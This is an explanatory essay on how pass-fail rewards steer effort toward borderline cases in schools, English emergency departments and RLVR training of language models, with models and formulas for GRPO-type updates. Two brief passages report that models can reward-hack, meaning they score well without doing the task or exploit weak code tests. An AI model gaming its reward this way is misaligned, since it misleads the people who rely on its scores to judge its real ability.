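# How pass-fail thresholds in rewards steer effort toward borderline cases

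## Pass-fail rewards and the question of where effort goes

A pass-fail reward depends only on whether a result clears a cutoff, not on by how much. Schools, hospitals and the companies that train language models all use such rewards, and a common worry is that they may pull effort toward cases near the cutoff. Suppose a state judges a school by how many of its pupils pass a maths test. One pupil is on course to finish 2 points short of the pass mark and another 30 points short, and a few weeks of tutoring would add about 3 points to either score. Tutoring the first pupil would raise the number who pass by one, while tutoring the second would not change it, even though that pupil would learn just as much. The same is true of tutoring a pupil who is already 30 points above the mark.

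The cutoff is the score, time or standard that separates a pass from a fail for a single case, such as a pupil, a patient or an answer to a maths problem. A case is borderline if its chance of passing is well away from both 0 and 1, so that modest effort can change the outcome. Distance from the cutoff is only a rough guide to which cases are borderline. A pupil who is 10 points short may be borderline if their scores swing by 15 points from one test to the next, but not if their scores are steady.

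Triage means shifting effort to borderline cases and away from those that look hopeless or safe. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff rank patients by urgency. People who triage around a cutoff instead rank cases by how likely a little effort is to turn a fail into a pass. Neal and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Left Behind by Design*, quote a teacher's description from the press: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also crossed off the pupils who could have passed if tested the next day, which left the ones in between.

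Pass-fail rewards give people an incentive to focus their effort on borderline cases. Whether they actually do so, how much, and at whose expense has to be settled by evidence, which comes from very different settings.

### A school, an emergency department and a language model

American schools worked under a pass-fail reward for more than a decade. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required pupils in certain grades to sit standardised tests, and each state defined the score that counted as proficient. States also set a yearly target for the share of a school's pupils who had to reach that score, which had to rise to 100% by 2014. In a column for VoxEU, Neal and Schanzenbach argued that the law gave schools almost no incentive to spend extra time on pupils far below grade level. Bringing a child up several grades in a short time takes enormous effort, if anyone can do it at all, and many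 pupils soon move to another school. The strongest pupils would be proficient without extra help. Schools therefore had the most reason to focus on pupils near the standard, whom educators called "bubble" students.

In an English emergency department, a patient counts as a pass if the hospital admits, transfers or discharges them within a cutoff of four hours from arrival. The NHS Constitution also sets a quota (a threshold on the share of cases that pass) of 95%. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the NHS last met the quota over a full year in 2013-14. In 2025-26 the figure was 74.9%, across 28 million attendances.

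Hospital cases differ from school ones because every patient arrives as a potential pass and becomes a fail if nothing happens within four hours. After that, no effort can restore the pass, so under this reward a patient at four hours and five minutes is a more hopeless case than any pupil. The King's Fund, a health think tank, noted in its 2019 analysis *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* that the target takes no account of how long a patient waits after a breach. The target therefore gives staff an incentive to give up on those patients, although the think tank added that they do not simply do so.

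*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses pass-fail rewards to train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check as right or wrong. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name, and *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the method as the standard recipe for teaching language models to reason. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) break the training loop into four steps. In one of their tasks, which serves as an example here, the model must combine the numbers 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100, using each at most once, into an expression that equals 952.

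1. Sample a batch of problems. Heckel and colleagues drew 512 at a time.
2. Let the current model write several attempts at each problem, in their case 16. Each sampled attempt is a *rollout*. Rollouts on the same problem differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. Run the checker on every rollout. Here it only has to work out the expression. Multiply (100 + 6) by 3 and by 75, subtract 50, divide by 25, and the result is 952, which scores 1. An expression that comes to 951 scores 0, and so does one that comes to 12.
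4. Update the model, so that it becomes more likely to write what the successful rollouts contained and less likely to write what the failures contained. Then go back to the first step with the slightly altered model.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, illustrates the last step with a group of four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update reinforces the two correct rollouts, which score above it, and suppresses the two wrong ones, which score below it. This is the idea behind GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that scores each rollout against the others on the same problem.

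A problem's pass rate, written *p*, is the probability that the checker marks one rollout on it correct. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the estimate of *p* is 0.25. The pass rate is like a pupil's chance of passing, but it can change a lot in a short time. On the number puzzles, Heckel and colleagues' starting model solved about 2.5% of the test problems, and after training it solved roughly three quarters or more. A problem can therefore be hopeless at the start of a training run, become borderline and be safe by the end.

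Effort here means both the computing time used for rollouts and how strongly each problem influences the update. The second follows from the algorithm's formula. Heckel and colleagues point out that the most popular algorithms, including GRPO, concentrate on problems with intermediate pass rates and give little weight to the very easy and the very hard. This closely resembles triage, although nobody intends it or selects problems to drop.

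### Effort, improvement and record

Effort on a case, real improvement in it and the recorded result are different things, and studies of pass-fail rewards often measure one and draw conclusions about another. If a teacher gives a pupil an extra hour on fractions, the hour is effort, any better understanding of fractions is improvement, and the test score is the recorded result. The pupil may learn nothing from the hour, and the score can rise because the pupil has practised the format of one particular exam. Neal and Schanzenbach mention a large literature on whether test-based accountability raises mastery of a subject or only measured performance on a certain kind of test.

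A hospital can raise the share of patients who leave its emergency department within four hours by having doctors see people sooner, or by admitting a patient to a ward at three hours and fifty minutes who could have gone home if staff had taken another half hour to decide.

The gap remains with language models, even though the checker is a program and the answer is either right or wrong. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models that laboratories had trained on right-or-wrong rewards with the models they started from. Every such comparison limits the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and an unfinished answer scores zero whatever it contains. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Yang attributed 82% of the change in the recorded pass rate to whether the model finished in time. On problems where the trained models did better at the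 4,000-token limit, they scored 0.68 and the original models 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the original models reached 0.80 on the same problems.

So a good part of that recorded gain came from finishing within the token limit, on problems the original models could mostly solve with more tokens. Whether this counts as improvement depends on how the model is used. Someone who runs it under a tight limit does get more right answers. Yang also found that where the original models already had enough tokens, the trained models were right more often on problems that both finished. Recorded scores can also be too low. Verma lists faulty reading of the answer as a common failure in training on school maths, where a correct solution scores 0 because the program looked for the answer in the wrong format.

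The kinds of evidence on pass-fail rewards differ in which of these quantities they get at directly.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies in schools and hospitals | Effort: what staff do, and the reasons they give | Whether pupils learned more or patients got better care |
| Before-and-after comparisons of pupils | The record: test scores of weak, middling and strong pupils | Who received the extra teaching, and whether scores reflect knowledge |
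| Randomised trials of teacher bonuses | The record, in schools with and without the bonus | Usually effort; also improvement, unless pupils sit a separate test with nothing riding on it |
| Hospital waiting times and exam marks | The record, in fine detail around the cutoff | Whether results just inside the cutoff come from better work or from better bookkeeping |
| RLVR experiments | Effort, as the size of each update, and the record, as pass rates before and after | Whether a higher pass rate means new ability |

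The last row is unusual because a researcher can log every rollout and compute how strongly each problem affected the model's training. No one can measure a teacher's attention this way. But the result concerns a training algorithm, so it is weak evidence about what a teacher would do.

### The cutoff and the quota

A cutoff creates a borderline for individual cases, and a quota creates another for the institution that handles them. Suppose a school has 200 pupils and must get 60% of them, or 120, to pass. If 117 are on course to pass, three more will decide whether the school meets its quota, so the obvious choice is to tutor a few borderline pupils. A school on course for 50 passes would need 70 more, and one on course for 180 could lose 60 and still meet the quota. Neither of these two schools gains much by getting one more pupil over the pass mark, even a pupil who is a single point short.

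Triage should then be strongest among pupils near the pass mark in schools near the required rate. A study that averages over all schools will dilute the effect and may find little triage even if some schools do a great deal of it. Neal and Schanzenbach made the related observation that, because No Child Left Behind judged schools on the level their pupils reached and not on their progress, schools with mostly advantaged pupils often faced little pressure. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils were constantly at risk of failing, even when those pupils were doing well for where they had started.

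Some pass-fail rewards have no quota. Basic RLVR maximises the average reward over all problems, so one more correct rollout counts the same however many others are correct. Paying a teacher a fixed bonus for each passing pupil would work the same way.

English hospitals as a whole are far below the 95% quota. The National Audit Office found that in 2025-26 major emergency departments met the four-hour limit for between 44% and 92% of their patients, so none reached 95%. Since 2023 NHS England has set lower interim quotas: 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and 85% by 2028-29. According to NHS Providers, the current quota for individual trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, is 82% by March 2027. With the national rate at about 75%, far more hospitals are within reach of these lower quotas than of 95%.

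The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026) describes an NHS England scheme that offered trusts a share of £80 million if their major department got 90% of patients through within four hours in March 2026 and kept 12-hour waits under 5%. A department at 44% had no realistic chance of reaching 90%, but the scheme also had a second route for the most improved trusts, which gave departments far below the threshold some reason to try.

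The reward covered only one month, which adds a borderline in time. The College reports that after a similar scheme in March 2025, performance improved for that month and dipped again in April, even though fewer patients came. Waits are usually worst in winter, so the time of year alone gives no reason to expect a worse April. One dip is weak evidence, and the College campaigns for a different remedy (freeing up hospital beds), but the pattern is consistent with extra effort concentrated in the rewarded month.

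### Why anyone uses pass-fail rewards

As Verma notes, a program that checks an answer returns the same score every time, immediately and with very little computing. The usual alternative in model training is a learned reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. That network takes computing time and makes mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, gives those mistakes as the reason for relying on rules in maths, coding and logic. The laboratory had observed that learned reward models are prone to *reward hacking* in large training runs, where the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task.

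Pass-fail rewards are also clear to the people they apply to. The King's Fund defended the four-hour target for this reason, though it agreed that the target distorts behaviour. Any patient can understand a promise of four hours, and the approaching limit creates urgency that helps get patients out of the department and into a bed. NHS England had proposed judging departments by their average wait. The King's Fund thought staff would find an average harder to keep in mind. It also showed that a graded measure can hide things too, using four imaginary departments with very different patterns of waiting that all averaged 173 minutes.

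Sometimes the cutoff is what matters. An expression that comes to 951 does not solve the puzzle, and a program that almost runs is not much use. Verma advises that a right-or-wrong reward is fine when the task really is pass-fail and the model already succeeds some of the time, but warns that a model may still be able to exploit a reward that a program can check, for instance when the tests for a piece of code are weak.

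Pass-fail measures fit pupils and patients much less well. A pupil one point under the pass mark knows about as much maths as a pupil one point over it. The National Audit Office cites an analysis by the Office for National Statistics which suggests that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving the department as those who wait two hours. Yet the four-hour figures count a wait of 12 hours and a wait of four hours and five minutes equally as fails. In 2025 NHS England set its first numerical target for the longer waits, which also combines a cutoff with a quota: no more than 10% of attendances should last 12 hours or more.

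## Why effort pays most near the cutoff: the economic model

A teacher who raises a pupil's score by three points may turn a fail into a pass or may leave the result unchanged, and nobody knows which before the exam. Neal and Schanzenbach include this uncertainty in a small economic model of a school. The model predicts that pupils far from the cutoff may get no extra help, as one would expect, but its prediction about which pupil gets the most help is more surprising.

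### The school's choice

Each pupil's test score is a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{ability} + \text{extra instruction} + \text{noise}$$

Ability is the score a pupil could expect after ordinary lessons alone, so it reflects earlier schooling and home life as well as talent. Each unit of extra instruction adds one point for any pupil. Noise is luck on test day, and Neal and Schanzenbach assume its distribution has a single peak, so small strokes of luck are more likely than large ones.

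The district makes sure that every pupil gets ordinary lessons. On top of that the school, which the model treats as a single decision-maker, chooses how much extra instruction *e* to give each pupil, at a constant cost *c* per point. It also suffers a penalty, Ψ, that grows with the number of pupils who fail. It tries to keep the sum of the two as low as possible:

$$\min_{e_i \ge 0}\;\; \Psi\Big[\sum_i F(\bar t - e_i - \alpha_i)\Big] + c\sum_i e_i$$

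Here α is ability, *t̄* is the cutoff, and *F*(…) is the chance that the pupil fails. Adding up those chances gives the expected number of failures. The penalty is convex, so each further failure adds more to it than the last.

Take a pupil of ability 45 and a cutoff of 50. This pupil needs luck of at least +5 to pass. One extra point of instruction brings that down to +4, so the point matters only if the pupil's luck falls between +4 and +5. The chance of this is roughly the height of the noise curve at that spot, its density *f*. Multiply it by Ψ′, the damage that one more failure would do, and the result is what the extra point is worth to the school. The school keeps going while that exceeds *c*, and stops where

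$$\Psi' \cdot f(\bar t - e_i - \alpha_i) = c$$

Ψ′ and *c* are the same for every pupil in the school. Only the density differs, and it differs greatly because luck between +4 and +5 is common, while luck between +29 and +30 is very rare.

### Six pupils and a pass mark of 50

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the pupil's ability. The marginal return, meaning the rise in the chance of passing from one more point, is then as follows.

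| Ability | Chance of passing without help | Gain from one more point (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 35 | 7% | 1.3 |
| 45 | 31% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 65 | 93% | 1.3 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 0.04 |

A point given to the pupil at 50 raises the pass rate about 90 times as much as a point given to the pupil at 20. In *Teaching to the rating*, Reback (2008) describes the same short-run incentive in school ratings based on pass rates and studies it in 1990s Texas.

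Schools don't tutor one point at a time, though, and larger gains affect the pupils at 35 and 65 differently. The first point raises both pupils' chances of passing equally. Each further point then helps the pupil at 35 more than the last, until they reach the cutoff, while each further point helps the pupil at 65 less. So the school has to judge help for a weak pupil by its total effect. Lifting the pupil at 20 by 30 points gives them an even chance of passing, which takes about 60 points of instruction per expected pass. Lifting the pupil at 45 by 10 points raises their chance from 31% to 69%, which takes about 26 points per expected pass. A larger gain for the pupil at 20 takes fewer points per expected pass, because it carries them past the steep part of the curve, but even the most efficient gain (about 41 points) takes more than 47.

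### The weakest pupil worth helping gets the most

Suppose that avoiding one failure is worth 30 points of instruction to the school. Another point is then worthwhile only if it raises a pupil's chance of passing by at least one thirtieth, or 3.3 percentage points. The gain from another point equals 3.3 percentage points at expected scores of 44 and 56. At 44 the gain is still rising, so the school should continue through the most productive points and stop at 56. Every pupil who gets help therefore ends at an expected score of 56, with a 73% chance of passing, wherever they started.

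Among the pupils who get help, weaker pupils therefore get more instruction. The pupil at 50 gets 6 points and the pupil at 45 gets 11. A pupil at 38 gets 18, the largest dose in the school. That is 29.5 points per expected pass, just inside the school's limit of 30. A pupil at 37 would need 19 points, or 30.2 per expected pass, and so gets nothing. Help stops abruptly at the lower end but tapers off at the upper end, where a pupil at 55 gets one point and a pupil at 57 gets none.

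Neal and Schanzenbach also prove that the school never skips a pupil in the middle while helping others on both sides. Suppose it raised the pupils at 38 and 50 to 56 and left out the pupil at 45. It could instead raise the pupil at 38 by 7 points to 45 and the pupil at 45 by 11 points to 56. That is the same 18 points it took to raise the first pupil from 38 to 56, and the two pupils still end up at 45 and 56, so the cost and the expected number of failures don't change. But the school has now stopped tutoring a pupil at 45, where the next point would raise the chance of passing by 3.5 percentage points, enough to justify its cost. The school could therefore improve on the new plan, and so on the original plan, which had the same cost and expected number of failures.

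The cliff depends more on the model's assumptions than the rest of the result does. Neal and Schanzenbach note that it need not appear if teachers are unsure how able a pupil is, and they care less about the exact shape than about the zero effort at both ends. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes*, use a closely related model in which the cost of helping a pupil rises with the square of the effort. Each extra hour spent on a pupil therefore adds more to the cost than the last, so a school no longer gives the most effort to the weakest pupil it helps. Instead, effort declines gradually on both sides of its peak.

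### What moves the neglected groups

A larger penalty for failure widens the range of pupils who get help. If avoiding a failure is worth 30 points of instruction, the school in the example helps everyone between about 37 and 56. At 40 points, it helps everyone between about 27 and 60, and at about 48 points it also helps the pupil at 20. If avoiding a failure is worth less than 25 points, the school helps nobody, because each point of instruction raises the chance of passing by only 4 percentage points even for a pupil exactly at the cutoff.

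Raising the cutoff moves the whole range upward. With a pass mark of 60, and a failure still worth 30 points, help goes to pupils between about 47 and 66. The pupil at 45, who had been getting 11 points of instruction, now gets none, and a pupil at 60 goes from none to 6. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that a higher standard can only help the most able pupils but may leave more of the least able without extra help, which conflicts with the political argument that high standards remedy low expectations. But they add that a higher cutoff also produces more failures, which raises the penalty for each one if the penalty is convex. If the higher pass mark made a failure worth 40 points, the pupil at 38 would get 32 points of instruction, far more than under the old mark.

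Whether a more accurate test helps the weakest pupils depends on how quickly the cost of extra teaching rises. More noise flattens the curve of marginal returns. With a standard deviation of 20, one extra point raises the chance of passing by 0.65 percentage points for the pupil at 20, up from 0.04, and by only 2 for the pupil at 50, down from 4. In the model of Macartney and colleagues, rising costs keep the extra teaching per pupil small, so more noise spreads effort over a wider range of pupils. With constant costs, more noise discourages the school from helping the weakest pupils. They need large gains, and a large gain is more worthwhile when the test is accurate, because a pupil lifted safely past the cutoff will almost certainly pass. At 30 points per failure, halving the standard deviation to 5 makes it worthwhile to help pupils at about 30, while raising it above 12 makes no pupil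 worth helping.

The model so far assumes that an hour of teaching adds as much to a weak pupil's score as to a strong one's. Economists more often assume that it adds more to the strong pupil's, which means weak pupils need more hours to reach the pass mark. If an hour adds only 0.8 of a point for the pupil at 38, an expected pass takes about 37 hours instead of 29.5, and the school drops that pupil. Macartney and colleagues found no sizeable difference of this kind in North Carolina's test scores, so the assumption of equal gains may be roughly right there.

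### When a quota decides the penalty

Under a convex penalty, the school with the most failures has the most to gain from preventing one. Under a quota, however, a school suffers the whole sanction if it misses the required pass rate and none otherwise. One more pass then matters only if the school would otherwise finish exactly one short, so its value is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of that happening.

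The school of 200 pupils again needs 120 passes, and we assume that luck moves the total by about 5 in either direction (one standard deviation). The chance that a single pass decides the outcome is about 7% if the school is on course for 117 passes, 1.6% if it is on course for 110, and below 0.01% if it is on course for 100. The chance also becomes tiny when the school is well above the quota. If the sanction is as bad as losing 400 points of extra instruction, a pass is worth about 30 points to the school at 117, so it will tutor as in the earlier example. A pass is worth only about 6 points to the school at 110, and gaining one would take more instruction than that with any pupil.

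The school at 110 could still try to gain many passes at once, just as it can give a weak pupil one large package of tutoring. Fifteen more passes would raise its chance of meeting the quota from 3% to 86%, which is worth 334 points, but would take effort equivalent to at least 375 points. If the sanction were heavy enough, the gain would exceed the effort, and the school would tutor a great many pupils at once. These figures assume that luck affects each pupil independently. An unexpectedly hard exam affects all pupils at once, which makes the total number of passes less predictable and gives schools further from the quota some reason to act.

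A quota weakens the incentive for those far below or far above the target, while a capped bonus weakens it only at the top. *The Effects of Capped Piece-Rate Teacher Bonuses* (Rahman, 2026) studies a North Carolina scheme that pays teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level courses taught in high schools) 50 dollars for each pupil who scores 3 or higher out of 5 on the external exam, up to 3,500 dollars a year. A teacher who expects 70 passes anyway has no financial reason to work for a seventy-first, and Rahman found no sign that the bonus changed results for such teachers. Below the cap, every pass earns the same 50 dollars, so a teacher who expects five passes gains as much from one more as a teacher who expects forty. A school far below a quota, by contrast, gains almost nothing from one more pass.

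### Linear rewards and several cutoffs

If the reward rises in a straight line with the score, one more point is worth the same at every score, and the noise density doesn't matter. Partial credit at several cutoffs falls between a single cutoff and a linear reward, and its effect depends on how far apart the cutoffs are. The table shows the value of one more point to the school, as a percentage of the reward for a full pass, again with noise of 10. With two cutoffs, reaching each one earns half the reward for a full pass. With the linear reward, each point earns one hundredth of it.

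| Ability | One cutoff at 50 | Cutoffs at 40 and 60 | Cutoffs at 20 and 80 | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 65 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Two cutoffs set close together spread the most intense effort over a wider range of pupils, but if they are far apart, the pupils in the middle are neglected. According to Neal and Schanzenbach, by spring 2007, 17 American states gave schools partial credit for pupils who cleared a lower threshold but not the top one.

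A second cutoff can matter even when no formal reward depends on it. North Carolina labelled pupils "superior" if they scored 11 points above the cutoff that counted under No Child Left Behind. The federal law attached no consequences to that label, yet Macartney and colleagues could explain the pattern of score gains only by assuming that teachers valued it. They estimated that the benefit of getting a pupil over the higher cutoff was about two thirds as large as at the official one.

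A linear reward removes the reason to favour borderline pupils, but it does not guarantee help for everyone. If every extra point takes the same amount of work, the school cares only about the total number of points and may stop before it has reached every pupil. Neal and Schanzenbach show that it will spread its effort only if raising one pupil by two points takes more work than raising two pupils by one point each, and then only if the penalty is steep enough. Knowledge also has no natural unit, so if moving from 20 to 21 takes more teaching than moving from 50 to 51, rewarding every point equally will still push effort toward the middle.

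Another option is to keep the cutoffs but give each pupil their own, based on last year's score, so that everyone is borderline. In simulations based on their North Carolina estimates, Macartney and colleagues found that switching to such targets could reduce inequality in scores by as much as 90% without lowering average effort, at the same cost in bonuses. Raising a single target for all pupils through the range of predicted scores increased average effort but also widened the gap between pupils. A policymaker who cared enough about equality would still do better with a single target, provided it was below about the 40th percentile.

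Another reason Neal and Schanzenbach favour measuring progress is that a common cutoff gives good teachers an incentive to leave schools with weak intakes, where staff have to work harder than staff elsewhere for the same standing. Rewarding progress removes that disadvantage, though yearly gains are noisier to measure than levels.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The basic prediction holds without many of the model's assumptions. A linear penalty would produce triage just as a convex one does. If each additional unit of effort is harder to provide than the last, effort no longer changes abruptly, but it still peaks near the cutoff. The prediction does require that the reward depend only on whether students reach the cutoff, that large strokes of luck be rarer than small ones, and that teachers can tell which students are close and direct their help accordingly.

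The last of these is the easiest to doubt. Rahman derives triage from a similar model but finds no evidence of it. Under the Advanced Placement bonus, the gains came at scores of 4 and 5, well above the 3 that earned the money. One explanation Rahman offers is that teachers could not easily identify pupils near a 3, because an outside body sets the exam and classroom tests match it imperfectly. Another is that people respond to a bonus by teaching better in general, and to a threatened sanction by concentrating on the cases that might avert it. The model cannot represent this second explanation, because it treats avoiding a penalty the same as earning a bonus.

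The model also assumes that teachers do more than the minimum only because of the penalty. A teacher who wants every pupil to learn has a reason to help that does not depend on the cutoff. Including this motive raises the value of helping every pupil. Pupils near the cutoff still get more help, but the value of helping pupils at 20 and 80 is no longer close to zero.

No one loses in Neal and Schanzenbach's version either, because the district protects ordinary lessons. The pupil at 20 gets no extra help but is no worse off. The model therefore cannot account for the small fall in maths scores they found among Chicago's weakest pupils. They suggest that schools may have pitched whole-class teaching at pupils near the standard. In Macartney and colleagues' model, pupils can lose out within the classroom, because each hour a teacher spends on one pupil makes it slightly harder to spend an hour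 on a classmate. They estimated that this effect is small for any pair of pupils, but it adds up across a class.

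## How a right-or-wrong reward sets the size of each training update

In RLVR, the algorithm's formula determines how strongly each problem changes the model. With a right-or-wrong reward, this effect follows much the same curve as in the school model. It peaks at a pass rate of one half and falls almost to zero as the pass rate nears 0 or 1.

### From skill to pass rate

Suppose a single number, θ, measures the model's skill at one problem, and the pass rate *p* is a logistic function of that skill:

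$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

This is exact in the simplest case, where a text has only two possible continuations, one right and one wrong. A language model gives each continuation a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of the right continuation is the logistic function of its score minus the wrong one's score.

The slope, *p*(1−*p*), is how fast the pass rate *p* rises with skill. It equals 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.05 when *p* is 0.05, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. If skill rises by 0.1, the pass rate rises by 2.5 percentage points on a problem the model solves half the time, but by only 0.1 points on one it solves 1% of the time.

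The bell shape arises for the same reason as in the school model, where the marginal return was the height of the noise curve. If luck followed a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, that height would equal *p*(1−*p*), apart from the choice of units.

### The update from one group of rollouts

A real model has billions of parameters, and no single number represents its skill at a problem. Each rollout has a *direction*, which is the small change to the parameters that would most increase the model's chance of writing that rollout again (formally, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability). GRPO takes three steps to combine the directions of all the rollouts on a problem.

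1. Compute the average reward in the group and its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from each other.
2. Subtract the average from each rollout's reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
3. Multiply each rollout's direction by its advantage and average over the group.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct rollouts contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.433 times their average direction, and the six wrong ones contribute 6 × (−0.58)/8 = −0.433 times theirs. The whole update is therefore the difference between the two average directions multiplied by 0.433, the standard deviation of the rewards.

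Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this always happens. If *k* of *G* rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each correct rollout has an advantage of (*G*−*k*)/(*G*σ) and each wrong one has −*k*/(*G*σ). Averaged over the group, the correct rollouts contribute *k*(*G*−*k*)/(*G*²σ) times their average direction, and the wrong ones contribute the same multiple of theirs with a minus sign. Since *k*(*G*−*k*)/*G*² is σ², that multiple is simply σ:

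$$\text{update} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where *s̄*₊ and *s̄*₋ are the average directions of the correct and the wrong rollouts. It may look odd that GRPO divides by σ and still ends up with an update proportional to σ. Without the division, the update would be proportional to σ².

The proof covers a single update on fresh rollouts. The identity leaves out GRPO's limit on how far a step can change the probability of each token, and the penalty it often applies when the model drifts from its starting point.

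Bay and Yearick also call σ the length of the update, which is true only if the difference between the two average directions has a length of one, and that length generally varies too. When a single rollout is correct, *s̄*₊ is just that rollout's direction, including the parts unrelated to correctness. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) point out in *ThinkPrior* that the squares of GRPO's advantages add up to the same total in every group that contains both right and wrong rollouts. If the rollouts' directions were equally long and perpendicular to each other, a group with one correct rollout would therefore move the model as far as an evenly split one, though more of that movement would be noise. Even then, problems with a pass rate near one half would have the most influence, because their rollouts are the most likely to include both outcomes.

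### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, which makes the multiplier on the difference in directions σ², or *k*(*G*−*k*)/*G*². The resulting method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also drops GRPO's division by the length of the answer, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer lighter if the answer is long. Apart from a constant factor, the update is the same as in an older method called RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others.

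The table shows both multipliers for a group of eight.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO advantage of each correct rollout | GRPO advantage of each wrong rollout | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
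| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong is a *silent group*. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the update. DAPO, an algorithm from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's division but discards silent groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) does this because the number of problems with only correct rollouts kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch affected the update.

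*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter biases training toward a narrow band of problems of middling difficulty, since hard and easy problems are the most likely to produce silent groups. GRPO already has this bias, because silent groups contribute nothing to its updates either. DAPO replaces them with more groups of the kind GRPO already learns from, which makes each update larger and less noisy but leaves the balance between hard and middling problems unchanged on average. *Reinforce-Ada* changes that balance by sampling more rollouts on hard problems.

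### Does GRPO favour middling problems or extreme ones?

Researchers' descriptions of GRPO's effect seem to contradict each other. Heckel and colleagues wrote that it concentrates on problems with intermediate pass rates. Liu and colleagues found a "question-level difficulty bias" that gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Verma takes up that point with a group split 7 to 1 and writes that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided".

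The table shows that Verma's description is partly right. In a group with one correct rollout, that rollout has an advantage of 2.65, far more than any rollout in an evenly split group. But the other seven rollouts have small advantages, and the multiplier for the whole group is 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split, so the overall update is smaller. Under Dr. GRPO, the update is also smaller than for an even split, and by a larger proportion (0.11 against 0.25).

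The rest of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Heckel and colleagues looked at the size of the update, meaning the multiplier in front of the difference in directions. Liu and colleagues looked at how much the algorithm values a given rise in the pass rate. The link between them is that the direction in which a problem's pass rate rises fastest already contains a factor of *p*(1−*p*):

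$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

This formula averages over all possible rollouts and does not assume a logistic curve. Dr. GRPO uses ∇*p* unchanged, so a percentage-point gain in pass rate counts equally on every problem. GRPO multiplies ∇*p* by 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), which is large near 0 and 1. This leaves a factor of √(*p*(1−*p*)), which still peaks at one half but has a flatter top. The next table gives both measures for large groups, relative to a problem with a pass rate of 0.5.

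| Pass rate | Size of update, Dr. GRPO | Size of update, GRPO | Value GRPO places on one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 20% | 5.0 times |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 36% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Dr. GRPO is like a school that counts expected passes. GRPO is like a school that gives 2.3 times as much weight to an extra percentage point for a pupil with a 5% chance of passing as for a pupil with a 50% chance. But an hour of tutoring raises the first pupil's chance by only 19% as much as the second's. The two factors multiply to 44%, so the second pupil still gets more attention under GRPO, but by a smaller margin than under Dr. GRPO.

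Hernandez, Koo and colleagues write in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) that GRPO's weight "blows up" on very hard and very easy problems. The weight GRPO gives each percentage point of pass rate does grow without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1, but the update itself shrinks toward zero.

### The objective behind the weights

If an algorithm values a small rise in *p* at 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), then adding up those values from zero shows what it is trying to maximise. The sum is

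$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

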